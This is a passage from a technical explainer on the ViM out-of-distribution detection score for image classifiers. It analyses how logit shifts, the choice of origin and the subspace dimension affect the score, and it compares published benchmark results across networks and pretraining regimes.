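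The normal model also gives a rough estimate of how much ViM loses by not using the best weights. If two independent scores have AUROCs of Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂), their best weighted sum has an AUROC of Φ(√(z₁² + z₂²)). On iNaturalist, BiT's AUROCs of 84.47% for L and 76.76% for the residual give 89.4% for the best sum, and Wang and colleagues measured 89.30% for ViM. On their other three OOD sets, ViM on BiT did slightly better than the formula predicts, so the two scores can't be exactly independent and normal there. Still, there is little sign that a better α would have raised the AUROC much.

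On ViT-B/16, ViM falls short of the prediction on all four sets, by 0.5 points on iNaturalist and up to 3.6 on ImageNet-O. Either a poor α or overlap in what the two scores detect could cause this. Wang and colleagues found no scaling factor that worked better overall on this network, so overlap is the more likely cause. Overlap is also consistent with the network's dimensions, which allow the logits to determine the residual completely.

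Under the same model, after both scores are standardised, the best weight for the residual relative to L is z_r / z_L, where z_r and z_L are the values of z for the two scores. For BiT this ratio is about 0.7 on iNaturalist, 0.8 on OpenImage-O, 2.3 on Textures and 2.6 on ImageNet-O. No single weight can be best for all four, but a weight of 1.3 would lower AUROC by at most about one point from its best value on each dataset, because AUROC changes slowly near the best weight. Matching the means only has to give a weight within a fairly wide range, so it can work well on a network like BiT even if it is not the right principle.

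### Adding a constant to every logit

Adding the same number k to all C biases leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged, but it does change ViM's ranking.

Hold the origin fixed at first, so that every residual stays the same. Let M be the mean maximum logit and m the mean residual length on the training images. The shift raises M to M + k, so α becomes α + k/m. It also raises every L by k. The new score is

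α r(x) − L(x) + k (r(x)/m − 1)

When k is positive, the last term lowers the score of images with below-average residuals and raises the score of those with above-average residuals; a negative k does the reverse. As k grows, the ranking approaches that of the residual alone. At k = −M, α is zero and only L is left. Changing k can therefore move ViM anywhere between its two component scores, even though k has no effect on classification.

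Adding the same number to every bias doesn't change the probabilities a classifier assigns to any image, but it can change α and the AUROC. In the normal example, adding 20 doubles α to 8 and raises AUROC from 90% to 93%. Subtracting 20 makes α zero and lowers AUROC to 76%.

The shift can also reverse the ranking of individual images. In the three-coordinate example of the previous section, inputs B and C scored 4.80 and 2.71, so B ranked as less familiar. B has a longer residual and higher logits than C. Subtracting 4 from both biases halves α from 16 to 8. B then scores 6.4 − 4.0 = 2.40 and C scores 3.2 + 0.31 = 3.51, so C ranks as less familiar.

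In practice, adding k to every bias also moves the origin, from o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b to o − k(Wᵀ)⁺1, where 1 is a vector of C ones. Fitting then measures the training features from a different point, which can change the principal subspace and the residuals. The move may be large, because in many networks it takes a large change in the features to raise all logits equally by even a small amount, so the origin must move far to offset k.

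With softmax and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradients for the C biases sum to zero, as do the gradients for the class vectors w_c. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average bias and the average class vector where random initialisation put them, and the logits tend to average roughly zero over the classes. α takes comparable values from one network to another because of this convention, which comes from how people initialise and train networks, not from the images.

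### When the mean maximum logit is negative

If the mean maximum logit is below zero, α is negative, and a longer residual makes an image look more familiar. In the three-coordinate example, subtracting 10 from both biases, again with the origin fixed, lowers the mean maximum logit from 8 to −2 and gives α = −4. Inputs A and B have the same logits, but B's residual is twice as long. A now scores −1.6 + 2.0 = 0.40 and B scores −3.2 + 2.0 = −1.20, so ViM ranks B as more familiar.

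This is unlikely with ordinary softmax training. If the logits of an image average about zero, the largest of them can hardly be negative.

Models trained with a sigmoid loss have no such safeguard. A sigmoid turns each logit into a separate probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−l)), so a logit of zero always means a probability of one half. Training on far more negative than positive examples pushes the logits down. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) trains a model to judge whether an image and a text belong together. A batch of about 16,000 matching pairs also gives about 268 million negative pairs, which don't match. With some of the negative pairs masked, the learned bias and the logits became more positive overall.

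Such a model can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The learned bias then adds the same constant to every class's logit, which changes α but not which class wins. A sufficiently negative bias would make α negative and reverse the role of the residual. This is a deduction from ViM's formula, not an observed failure, because the sigmoid experiments did not test OOD detection. Checking the sign of α before using ViM with such a model would catch the problem.

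Scaling the residual by sd(L) / sd(r) would avoid the problem, because a standard deviation is never negative and does not change when a constant is added to every logit. The residuals would still depend on k unless the user also chose an origin that doesn't involve the biases.

### Multiplying every logit by a factor

Multiplying W and b by a positive factor t multiplies every logit by t. The predicted classes stay the same, but the probabilities become more extreme if t is above one. Engineers often rescale logits this way after training, dividing them by a "temperature" so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy.

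The origin does not move, because the factor cancels in (Wᵀ)⁺b. The residuals are therefore unchanged, while the mean maximum logit and α both grow by the factor t. Dividing the new score by t, which leaves the ranking unchanged, gives

α r(x) − (1/t) ln Σ exp(t l_c)

where α and l_c are the original values. The sum contains exp(t MaxLogit) and has C terms, none of them larger. The subtracted quantity therefore lies between MaxLogit(x) and MaxLogit(x) + (ln C)/t. With 1,000 classes and t = 10, the gap is at most 0.69. For large t the ranking approaches that of

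α r(x) − MaxLogit(x)

When t is very small, the subtracted quantity approaches the mean logit plus a constant that is the same for every image. If a softmax-trained network's mean logit barely changes between images, the residual then determines most of the ranking.

Rescaling the logits usually matters less than shifting them. L and MaxLogit are nearly equal when the classifier is confident, so making the logits larger mainly affects images whose probability is spread over several classes. In the three-coordinate example, input C has logits 3 and 3, and an input at (4, 1, 0.68) has logits 8 and 2. With α = 16, the scores are 2.71 for C and 2.88 for the other input. Doubling all logits raises α to 32 and the scores to 6.11 and 5.76. C is now the less familiar of the two, because the amount that its two equal logits add to L is smaller relative to the logits themselves.

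All this assumes that the user recomputes α after rescaling the logits. If the logits grow by a factor t and α stays the same, the residual loses weight relative to them, roughly as if the user had divided α by t.

Training choices can change the size of the logits less evenly. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) examines label smoothing, which reserves a little of the target probability for the wrong classes, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Both significantly reduced the maximum logits, more for ID images than for OOD images, which made the two harder to separate. The paper reports that this hurt MaxLogit and a score that combines logits with nearest neighbours. ViM should also perform worse, since it subtracts L.

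The matching constant α could add to the harm. If the residuals stay the same, α falls in proportion to the mean maximum logit. But if the gap in L between ID and OOD images shrinks by more than the logits do overall, the best weight for the residual falls by less than α, and may even rise. ViM would then give the residual too little weight when the logits had become less informative.

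## Choosing the origin and the dimension of the principal subspace

The residual depends on the origin from which ViM measures features and the number D of directions it keeps. Wang and colleagues compute the origin from the last layer's weights and biases and set D by a rule of thumb. Other subspace detectors use the training mean as the origin, and some software sets D from the data. The origin has little effect on the average residual of familiar images at the large values of D usual for ImageNet classifiers, but with a small D it can determine which inputs look unfamiliar.

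### Three origins

ViM sets the origin to o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, the point that cancels the biases. The score doesn't require the biases to cancel, because ViM uses o only to compute the residual.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) uses the training mean μ as the origin instead. The PCA detector in PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, does this. *Revisit PCA based Technique* (Guan, 2023) also subtracts μ before projecting a feature. *WDiscOOD Out of Distribution Detection via Whitened Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Chen, 2023) measures distance in a residual space from the centroid of all training data.

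A third option is the raw zero point of the feature space, which needs no calculation. It equals o if the last layer has no biases. Otherwise the length of o is at most ‖b‖/σ, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of W, so o is near zero when ‖b‖ is small compared with σ.

When N exceeds C, many points besides o cancel the biases, because adding any vector from the null space of Wᵀ to o leaves Wᵀo unchanged. The pseudoinverse picks the bias-cancelling point closest to zero, but a user could equally take the one closest to the training mean, μ − (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀμ + b). Cancelling the biases is therefore not a sufficient reason to prefer o.

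### When the origin changes the subspace

ViM finds its principal subspace from the mean squares and products of the training features about o. These are related to the ordinary covariance matrix S by

(1/K) Σᵢ (xᵢ − o)(xᵢ − o)ᵀ = S + (μ − o)(μ − o)ᵀ

This follows from writing xᵢ − o as (xᵢ − μ) + (μ − o) and multiplying out. The cross terms vanish because deviations from the mean sum to zero. The identity holds for any origin o, and setting o = 0 gives S + μμᵀ.

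The last term adds mean square only along the direction from o to the training mean. If the distance between them is large compared with the spread of the features, the leading eigenvector points almost exactly along this direction. ViM then uses one of its D directions to represent the position of the training data, leaving D − 1 for the data's variation.

Suppose features have three uncorrelated coordinates with mean (10, 0, 0) and standard deviations 1, 2 and 0.5, and o is (0, 0, 0). The variances are 1, 4 and 0.25, while the mean squares about o are 101, 4 and 0.25. With D = 1, PCA about the mean keeps the second coordinate and ViM keeps the first.

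| Input | Residual about the mean, D = 1 | Residual about o, D = 1 | Residual about either, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 6, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (10, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The input (5, 0, 0) is half as long as a typical training feature and has a nonzero residual only when the origin is the mean. The input (10, 6, 0) is three standard deviations out along the second coordinate and has a nonzero residual only when the origin is o. With D = 2, both origins keep the first two coordinates, so they give the same residuals.

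The same thing happens in any number of dimensions if μ − o lies in the span of the D leading eigenvectors of S. The extra term then increases mean squares only inside that span, so the principal subspace stays the same. The residuals also stay the same, because μ − o has no component outside the subspace.

Even if the offset lies partly outside the principal subspace, its effect on the training average is limited. A standard result on the eigenvalues of such sums implies that the mean squared residual about o with D directions lies between the mean squared residuals about μ with D and D − 1 directions. Moving the origin from μ to o therefore increases the mean squared residual by no more than removing one dimension would. In the example with D = 1, the value about o is 4.25, between 1.25 and 5.25. With D = 1000, one dimension more or less hardly matters.

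This limit applies to averages over training images, so an individual OOD image can behave differently. If every coordinate of a feature shrinks towards o, the feature moves mainly along the offset direction. ViM keeps that direction, so the movement adds nothing to the residual. PCA about the mean may discard it, in which case the residual includes the full movement. ViM can still detect such an image through L, because shrinking a feature towards o also reduces the differences between its logits.

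A programmer can easily mix the two origins by subtracting o from the features and passing the result to a standard PCA routine, which then subtracts the mean as well. The routine returns directions suited to the mean, but the code measures residuals from o. In the example with D = 1, a typical training image would have a residual of about 10 and the half-length input a residual of only 5, so that input would look more in-distribution than the training image. An earlier release of pytorch-ood avoids this with a setting that stops the covariance routine from subtracting the mean. The newer code computes the matrix about o directly.

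OODEEL, a detection library documented in DEEL's *OOD methods*, offers both origins for ViM. The default is o, and the user can select the mean instead. The code uses the same point to find the directions and to measure residuals.

### When no origin cancels the biases

Wang and colleagues state that l = Wᵀ(x − o) for every feature x. Substituting the formula for o gives

Wᵀ(x − o) = Wᵀx + Πb

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the range of Wᵀ, meaning the set of logit vectors that Wᵀx can produce. The statement is therefore exact only if b lies in that range.

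If the class vectors are linearly independent, this is true of any b. For ViT-B/16, the range has at most 768 of the 1,000 dimensions, so no origin can cancel the part of b in the other 232 or more. If b pointed in a random direction, this part would be about 48% as long as b. Trained biases aren't random, so the true share could be much smaller or larger.

Suppose there is one feature and two classes, with logits 2x + 6 and −2x + 2. Cancelling the first bias requires an origin of −3, and cancelling the second requires 1. The least-squares compromise is o = −1, which gives 2x + 2 and −2x − 2. Both are 4 lower than the original logits for every x. Because the error is the same for both classes, it doesn't affect their softmax probabilities. With more classes, the error can differ between classes, but it is still the same for every image.

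Exact cancellation can be difficult or impossible even when C is below N. If the class vectors add up to zero, so do the components of Wᵀx for every x, and no origin can cancel biases with a non-zero average. If the class vectors add up to nearly zero, an exact solution may exist but lie far away. A component of 0.1 in b along a direction with singular value 0.001 would move o by 100 units. Software that computes pseudoinverses usually treats singular values below some cutoff as zero, so a small change in the cutoff could move o a long way.

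Using the training mean as the origin avoids this problem. With a large D, though, a distant origin should do only limited harm to ViM, because it mainly creates one very large eigenvalue and takes up one of the D principal directions.

### Rules for choosing D

Wang and colleagues suggest setting D to the number of classes, C, because earlier work represented the features of each class by a single direction, so that C directions are enough for all the classes. This reasoning does not account for variation within a class. For networks such as ViT-B/16, where N may be less than C, they recommend a value between N/3 and 2N/3. In their experiments, they set D to 1,000 when N was above 1,500 and to 512 otherwise.

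| Rule | ResNet-50 (N = 2048) | ViT-B/16 (N = 768) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1000 | impossible |
| Between N/3 and 2N/3 | 683 to 1365 | 256 to 512 |
| Values in the experiments | 1000 | 512 |
| N/2 | 1024 | 384 |

The recommendations agree fairly well for ImageNet classifiers. For ViT-B/16, D = 512 is 2N/3, the top of the recommended range. But a network with 512 features, such as ResNet-18, would have no residual directions left at D = 512.

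pytorch-ood has no default for D, so the user must supply a value. If that value exceeds N, the code replaces it with N/2 and logs a warning. It makes no such correction when D equals N, which leaves α undefined.

When there are few classes, setting D to the number of classes gives a much smaller value than the other rules, and users have chosen larger ones. DEEL's *Virtual Logit Matching (VIM) method*, a worked example for the same library, uses D = 40 for a CIFAR-10 network, four times the number of classes. ViM reaches an AUROC of 94.8% with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. For a small network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, the example uses D = 500, and AUROC is 96.5% with the digits 5 to 9 as OOD. The example tries only one D for each network, so it doesn't show whether the number of classes (10 or 5) would have been worse.

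### Choosing D by retained variance

A common alternative in PCA is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance. DEEL's default share is 99%. Its code keeps as many directions as possible without exceeding that share, so the subspace usually retains slightly less than 99% of the variance.

The code computes this share from mean squares about the chosen origin, so with ViM's origin o, the total includes the squared distance from o to the training mean, which isn't variance. In the three-coordinate example, the default gives D = 2 when the origin is the mean but D = 1 when it is o, because the offset direction then accounts for 96% of the total mean square.

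A longer offset makes this worse. If the training mean were (30, 0, 0), the first direction would account for 99.5% of the total, and the code would set D to zero. The residual would then be the whole distance from o to the feature, so any feature longer than usual would look unfamiliar, even one that gives strong evidence for a known class.

Let T be the total variance and m the length of the offset. Discarding 1% of the total mean square discards about 0.01 (1 + m²/T) of the variance. If m² is nine times T, this is 10% of the variance. A user who wants D to reflect variance alone can compute the share from the eigenvalues of S or use the mean as the origin.

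### Why ViM is not very sensitive to D

Wang and colleagues varied D on BiT and ViT-B/16 and found that performance changed little over a wide range of values. They suggest tuning D on a held-out OOD dataset where the application permits it.

Part of the explanation is that α adjusts to D. Raising D leaves fewer eigenvalues in the residual, so the residuals of the fitting images shrink and α grows. With M as the mean maximum logit, the definition of α gives

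α r(x) = M r(x) / mean(r)

Changing D therefore affects the score only through the length of an image's residual relative to the average. If OOD features had 1.5 times the mean square of ID features along every discarded direction, their root-mean-square residual length would be about 22% greater than that of ID features for any D.

However, a ranking also depends on how much residuals vary between familiar images. Suppose that there are k = N − D discarded directions, and that ID features have independent normal coordinates with equal variance along them. The squared residual then has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k). Taking the square root roughly halves this, so the relative spread of r is about

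1 / √(2k)

The standard deviation of the residual's length is 2.2% of its mean for k = 1048, as on BiT with D = 1000, and 4.4% for k = 256, as on ViT-B/16 with D = 512. If OOD residuals were 5% longer on average with the same spread, the residual alone would reach an AUROC of 95% with 1,048 directions but only 79% with 256. Under this model, the choice of D would matter a great deal, but in the experiments it did not.

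The published results for BiT suggest that the real spread is much larger. Suppose instead that r is normally distributed with the same standard deviation on every set of images, so that AUROC = Φ(d / √2) as in the previous section. The AUROC of the residual alone then gives the distance between the ID and OOD means in standard deviations. An ID mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 2.0 reproduce all four of the mean OOD residuals that Wang and colleagues report:

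| OOD set | AUROC of the residual alone | Mean residual, measured | Mean residual, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 76.76% | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| OpenImage-O | 80.58% | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| ImageNet-O | 81.57% | 5.16 | 5.14 |
| Textures | 97.66% | 8.16 | 8.22 |

The implied relative spread is 77%, about 35 times the value for equal and independent directions. This estimate is rough, because a normal distribution with these values would give about one ID image in ten a negative length, which is impossible. But the fit is close enough to rule out a spread of a few percent.

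Unequal eigenvalues explain some of the difference. For independent normal coordinates with unequal variances, the formula still holds approximately with (Σλ)² / Σλ² in place of k, where the sums run over the discarded eigenvalues. If these eigenvalues fell by a factor of e every 50 directions, 1,048 of them would give a value of about 100, and the relative spread would be 7%.

Dependence between coordinates probably matters more. Some images produce stronger features than others, which lengthens their components along many directions at once. If this shared scale has a relative spread of c, the relative variance of r is roughly 1/(2k) + c². With c = 20%, the total spread is 20.1% for k = 1048 and 20.5% for k = 256, so reducing k barely changes it. A shared scale would explain both the large spread of real residuals and the weak effect of D.

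D still can't be too small or too large. When it is near zero, the residual is close to the feature's full distance from o. As D approaches N, only directions with almost no training variation remain in the residual, so α becomes very large, and a single unusual activation or even numerical error could dominate the score.

### How many training images the subspace needs

The residual depends only on which subspace ViM keeps, so the individual eigenvectors need not be accurate. Sampling error can easily swap two directions with nearly equal eigenvalues on either side of the cut at D, but this hardly changes the mean squared residual. Larger errors arise when the sample is small compared with the number of features.

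If all N coordinates were independent with a true variance of 1, the eigenvalues estimated from K images would range from about (1 − √(N/K))² to (1 + √(N/K))²:

| | K = 200,000 | K = 12,800 |
|---|---|---|
| N = 2048 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.36 to 1.96 |
| N = 768 | 0.88 to 1.13 | 0.57 to 1.55 |

A small sample inflates α because ViM discards the directions with the lowest estimated variances, and many of those estimates are too low by chance. Equal variances are close to a worst case, because directions are easier to tell apart when their true variances differ widely. This fits the finding in *CORE* that ViM lost less than one point of AUROC with 1% of the ImageNet training set, or about 12,800 images.

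A value of K between D and N is riskier. With N = 2,048, D = 1,000 and K = 1,500, at least 548 of the 1,048 discarded directions have no training variation, although new familiar images vary along them.

The sample should also cover all the classes. The 200,000 images that Wang and colleagues drew include about 200 per class on average, and a 1% sample includes about 13. If a sample left out some classes, the directions that distinguish them could end up in the residual, and ViM would tend to score ordinary images of those classes as out-of-distribution.

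### Learning the subspace from outlier examples

PCA chooses directions using familiar images alone, so OOD images may not differ from them along the directions it discards. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn the directions with the help of auxiliary outliers, images from outside the training classes that stand in for OOD inputs. Their method, RecOE, usually retrains the network at the same time, so it isn't a post-hoc score.

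RecOE learns one subspace for ID features and another for outlier features. It first scales every feature to unit length and then subtracts a running mean, with a separate mean for each subspace. Scaling to unit length removes differences in overall feature strength, which probably account for much of the variation in ViM's residual. Written so that higher values mark less familiar images, the score is

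E_in(x) − E_aux(x)

where E_in and E_aux are the squared residuals from the ID subspace and the outlier subspace. There is no logit term. The logits affect the result only through the classification loss during training, so RecOE doesn't combine the two kinds of evidence as ViM does.

The training loss rewards short residuals from an image's own subspace and long residuals from the other subspace, and it penalises overlap between the two. According to Shen and colleagues, the reward for long residuals stops at a margin, which they set to 5 for ImageNet. A unit-length feature minus a mean of unit-length features has a squared length of at most 4, so no residual on ImageNet can reach that margin, and the reward applies at every length.

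The subspace has 64 dimensions out of 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 out of 2,048 for ImageNet, where ViM's D is about twice as large. Training begins with half the final number of dimensions and adds the rest in stages. On ImageNet, this gave an AUROC of 91.06%, compared with 90.72% when training used all the final dimensions from the start.

The following results are for ResNet-50, averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places. The PCA baseline is Guan's method.

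| Method | Network | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA baseline | original | 84.36% | 57.44% |
| RecOE, two subspaces | original | 46.78% | 88.18% |
| RecOE, ID subspace only | retrained | 38.18% | 90.58% |
| RecOE, two subspaces | retrained | 36.32% | 91.06% |

Learning the subspaces accounts for most of the gain, even with the feature extractor frozen. Once the network is retrained, adding the second subspace improves FPR95 by only 1.86 points, which is less than the full method's standard deviation of 2.04 points across three runs. Shen and colleagues discuss ViM but don't use it as a baseline, so these results don't show how much RecOE would gain over a score that combines a residual with logits.

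The gains also vary with the kind of OOD image. Relative to the PCA baseline, FPR95 fell from 95.44% to 7.85% on iNaturalist but rose from 46.05% to 55.08% on Textures. The auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet-21K, which has many plant classes, and the iNaturalist test images are all plants. The learned subspaces may therefore work best on OOD images that resemble the outliers used in training.

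Another experiment used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers, with the same test sets. Compared with ordinary training with outliers, RecOE reduced FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57%, but it also reduced AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that RecOE does not rely solely on a diverse set of outliers, though the five-point loss in AUROC suggests that the choice of outliers still matters a good deal.

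## When adding the residual to the logits helps and when it hurts

ViM is worth using only if α r(x) − L(x) detects OOD images better than either r(x) or L(x) alone. In the original experiments it nearly always did. Most later studies compare ViM with L(x) but not with r(x) alone, and in those studies ViM's advantage over L(x) depends much more on the network and the OOD images.

### The original results on six networks

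Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the ID data and OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O as the OOD sets. They tested three convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d) and three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin and DeiT). ViT-B/16 and Swin had pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, before their final training on ImageNet-1K. The other four trained on ImageNet-1K only. The averages over the four OOD sets, in percent, were:

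| Network | AUROC: L | Residual | ViM | FPR95: L | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.48 | 84.14 | 90.91 | 79.68 | 56.23 | 41.46 |
| RepVGG | 76.36 | 84.19 | 87.81 | 78.99 | 59.00 | 50.50 |
| ResNet-50d | 71.08 | 87.01 | 89.22 | 78.39 | 58.55 | 52.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.90 | 92.93 | 96.23 | 22.43 | 30.23 | 18.07 |
| Swin | 87.77 | 92.88 | 94.11 | 35.08 | 37.38 | 31.04 |
| DeiT | 72.80 | 84.15 | 85.25 | 70.14 | 74.13 | 69.95 |

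On average, ViM beats both of its parts on every network and by both measures. It also has a higher AUROC than both parts in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and OOD set. The exception is ResNet-50d with ImageNet-O, where the residual alone reaches 81.15% and ViM 81.02%. (For DeiT on ImageNet-O, the supplement by Wang and colleagues prints an AUROC of 95.30% for ViM, but the stated average of 85.25% implies 75.30%.)

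The FPR95 results are slightly less consistent. ViM beats both of its parts in 20 of the 24 combinations. In the other four, L alone does better than ViM on ImageNet-O with Swin and DeiT and on Textures with DeiT, and the residual alone does better on ImageNet-O with ResNet-50d.

The residual alone has a higher average AUROC than the logit score L on five of the six networks. Adding the logits to the residual raises AUROC by only 1.1 points on DeiT and 1.2 on Swin, compared with 6.8 on BiT. L has the higher average on the sixth network, ViT-B/16, where adding the residual raises it by 1.3 points.

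The Mahalanobis score had the second-highest AUROC on every network except Swin. It trailed ViM by 4.29 points on BiT (86.62% against 90.91%) but by only 0.21 on ViT-B/16 (96.02% against 96.23%) and 0.22 on DeiT. On ViT-B/16 and DeiT, ViM's main advantage over the Mahalanobis score was therefore that it requires much less computation.

On DeiT, ViM has the best AUROC of the nine scores tested, 12 points above L, but its FPR95 is almost the same as L's. MSP (66.43%), MaxLogit (64.49%) and ODIN (63.92%), which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image, all have a lower FPR95 than ViM. This may be because a minority of ordinary images have very long residuals, which would push the 95% threshold up even if the residual still ranks most pairs of images correctly. The results for the residual alone fit this explanation, since it beats L by 11 points in AUROC but has a worse FPR95.

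### Short residuals and long residuals

BiT shows how much the benefit depends on the OOD images. Wang and colleagues explain the differences by the mean length of the residual on each set:

| OOD set | Mean residual | AUROC: L | Residual | ViM | Share of L's shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 84.47% | 76.76% | 89.30% | 31% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 84.77% | 80.58% | 91.54% | 44% |
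| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 63.59% | 81.57% | 83.87% | 56% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 81.09% | 97.66% | 98.92% | 94% |

ViM removes almost all of the gap between L's AUROC and 100% on Textures, where residuals are longest, but less than a third of it on iNaturalist, where they are shortest. ViM came third on iNaturalist, behind KL Matching (92.95%) and ReAct (91.45%), which limits unusually large feature values before computing L.

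The order of the four sets fits the explanation, but the gain also depends on how poorly the logits perform on their own. ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O have nearly equal mean residuals, yet ViM gains 20 points over L on ImageNet-O and 7 on OpenImage-O. L has a much lower AUROC on ImageNet-O because that set contains only images that misled a classifier.

Short residuals are also not a fixed property of the plant photographs in iNaturalist. On RepVGG, ResNet-50d, Swin and DeiT, the residual alone detects these plants better than L does, and on ViT-B/16 the two are almost equal, at 98.57% and 98.66%. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the plants require fine distinctions between classes, which the residual does not make. That explanation should apply to all six networks, but the residual falls far behind L only on BiT, so something about BiT's features must contribute.

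Wang and colleagues note that ViM helps less on OOD sets with small residuals and that, because it does not retrain the network, its performance is limited by the features the network already produces.

The choice of test sets somewhat favors ViM. Averaged over the four sets, ViM beats L by 12.4 points on BiT, and about three quarters of that gain comes from Textures and ImageNet-O. About a fifth of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled from each of these two sets contain a known object, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 19% on Textures. ViM's FPR95 on Textures with BiT is 4.69%. If the sample is representative, ViM must reject at least three quarters of the Textures images that contain a known object. It probably responds to the appearance of a close-up pattern, even when the pattern belongs to a known object such as a zebra.

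### Re-testing on images without known objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to remove this problem. They also cleaned samples of eleven older sets and compared results before and after. In Places, a set of scene photographs, 59.5% of images contained a known object. With a vision transformer, cleaning the Places sample lowered the FPR95 of MSP by 19.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis score by 26.3, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

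For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and run at 384 pixels, ViM was the best of the tested scores on the older, uncleaned sets. On NINCO, which is cleaned, the Mahalanobis score did better, with an FPR95 of 27.5% against ViM's 32.6%. NINCO also has different classes from the older sets, so cleaning alone may not explain the change in ranking.

Across their 26 classifiers, ViM was the best of the available scores on only two, a BiT and a small ConvNeXt, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Grouping the classifiers by pretraining gives the following average FPR95 on NINCO:

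| Pretraining | Classifiers | MSP | L | ViM | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | 9 | 56.4% | 49.3% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| None | 12 | 69.8% | 79.0% | 68.7% | 62.0% |
| CLIP, some with further training | 4 | 56.5% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 50.0% |

The remaining classifier is the EfficientNet on which ViM's FPR95 was 28 points higher than L's. The relative Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class mean minus the distance to the mean of all training features.

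On the twelve networks without pretraining, ViM improves on L by 10 points, but L does so poorly on them that even MSP beats it easily. ViM is only about one point better than MSP on average, and it is worse on five of the networks. One of the five is a ResNet-50, and Guan also reports weak results for ViM on this kind of network. Adding the residual can therefore make up for much of L's poor performance without giving a better detector than MSP, the simplest baseline.

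### Pretraining and training recipes

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that architecture is not the main reason ViM improves on L more for some networks than for others. ViT-B/16 and DeiT have essentially the same design, with 768 features each, but ViM improves AUROC over L by 1.3 points on ViT-B/16 and by 12.5 on DeiT. The two networks differ in pretraining data and training method.

Pretraining affects ViM's absolute performance. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested six architectures with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, and ViM had a lower FPR95 on the pretrained version every time. The improvement ranged from 1 point on a DeiT3 to 37 points on ViT-B/16. ImageNet-21K contains some of NINCO's classes, so the pretrained networks might already know them, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped on those classes and on the rest.

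Pretraining also improves L, so an improvement in ViM doesn't by itself show that pretraining makes the residual more useful. On five of the six architectures, ViM's advantage over L was smaller with pretraining than without. On SwinV2, pretraining left ViM worse than L, with an FPR95 of 54.8% compared with 40.0%.

A larger study shows the same pattern. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, evaluated 44 ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Textures and SSB-hard, a set of ImageNet-21K classes chosen for their closeness to the ImageNet-1K ones. Ten architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, and on eight of them ViM's advantage over L is smaller with it. Six of the ten pairs, with FPR95 averaged over the five OOD sets:

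| Network | Pretrained: L | ViM | Not pretrained: L | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 40.1% | 29.5% | 90.9% | 52.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.0% | 28.7% | 68.0% | 48.4% |
| DeiT3-B | 54.7% | 41.1% | 82.3% | 44.7% |
| SwinV2-B | 35.5% | 35.7% | 66.2% | 49.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.7% | 26.9% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 38.9% | 33.4% | 59.0% | 68.1% |

The exceptions are the plain vision transformers in the last two rows, where the residual helps after pretraining and hurts without it. ViT-B/16 was also the only exception among Bitterwolf and colleagues' six architectures.

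This explains an apparent conflict with Müller and Hein's earlier study of 296 vision transformers. Of these, 222 came from a single project that trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on either ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K with many combinations of settings. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, ViM had an FPR95 below 40% on NINCO for some of the models, while MaxLogit ranged from 43% to 62% on the ViT-B/16 models. The Mahalanobis score did better still, reaching 28.5% on one of them. For models trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the other scores that use features no longer outperformed those that use only logits.

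Because the settings formed a common grid, this is a fairly clean test of pretraining data. But the exceptional transformers in *Mahalanobis++* come from the same project, so the finding may be specific to that way of training. In ConvNeXt, DeiT3 and SwinV2, mainly L deteriorates without pretraining, which leaves more room for the residual to help. Strong regularisation during training may be responsible, since label smoothing and mixup are known to bring the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images closer together. Neither study isolates this cause.

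The other 74 transformers started from CLIP pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Some were "soups", networks whose weights are the average of several fine-tuned versions. The soups were among the better detectors with MaxLogit, but ViM failed on them completely. In *Mahalanobis++*, however, ViM beat L by 2 to 4 points of FPR95 on all three CLIP-pretrained classifiers. Those classifiers were also trained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes in an additional stage, which may have given their features a structure better suited to ViM.

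Averaged over all 44 classifiers, the FPR95 was 41.9% for ViM, 53.0% for L and 52.7% for MSP. ViM beat L on 35 of the 44. ViM was also the best score not based on the Mahalanobis distance, and about as good as the ordinary Mahalanobis score (42.5%). Müller and Hein's new score, Mahalanobis++, did best at 34.9%. It divides each feature by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

### Near and far images on the same network

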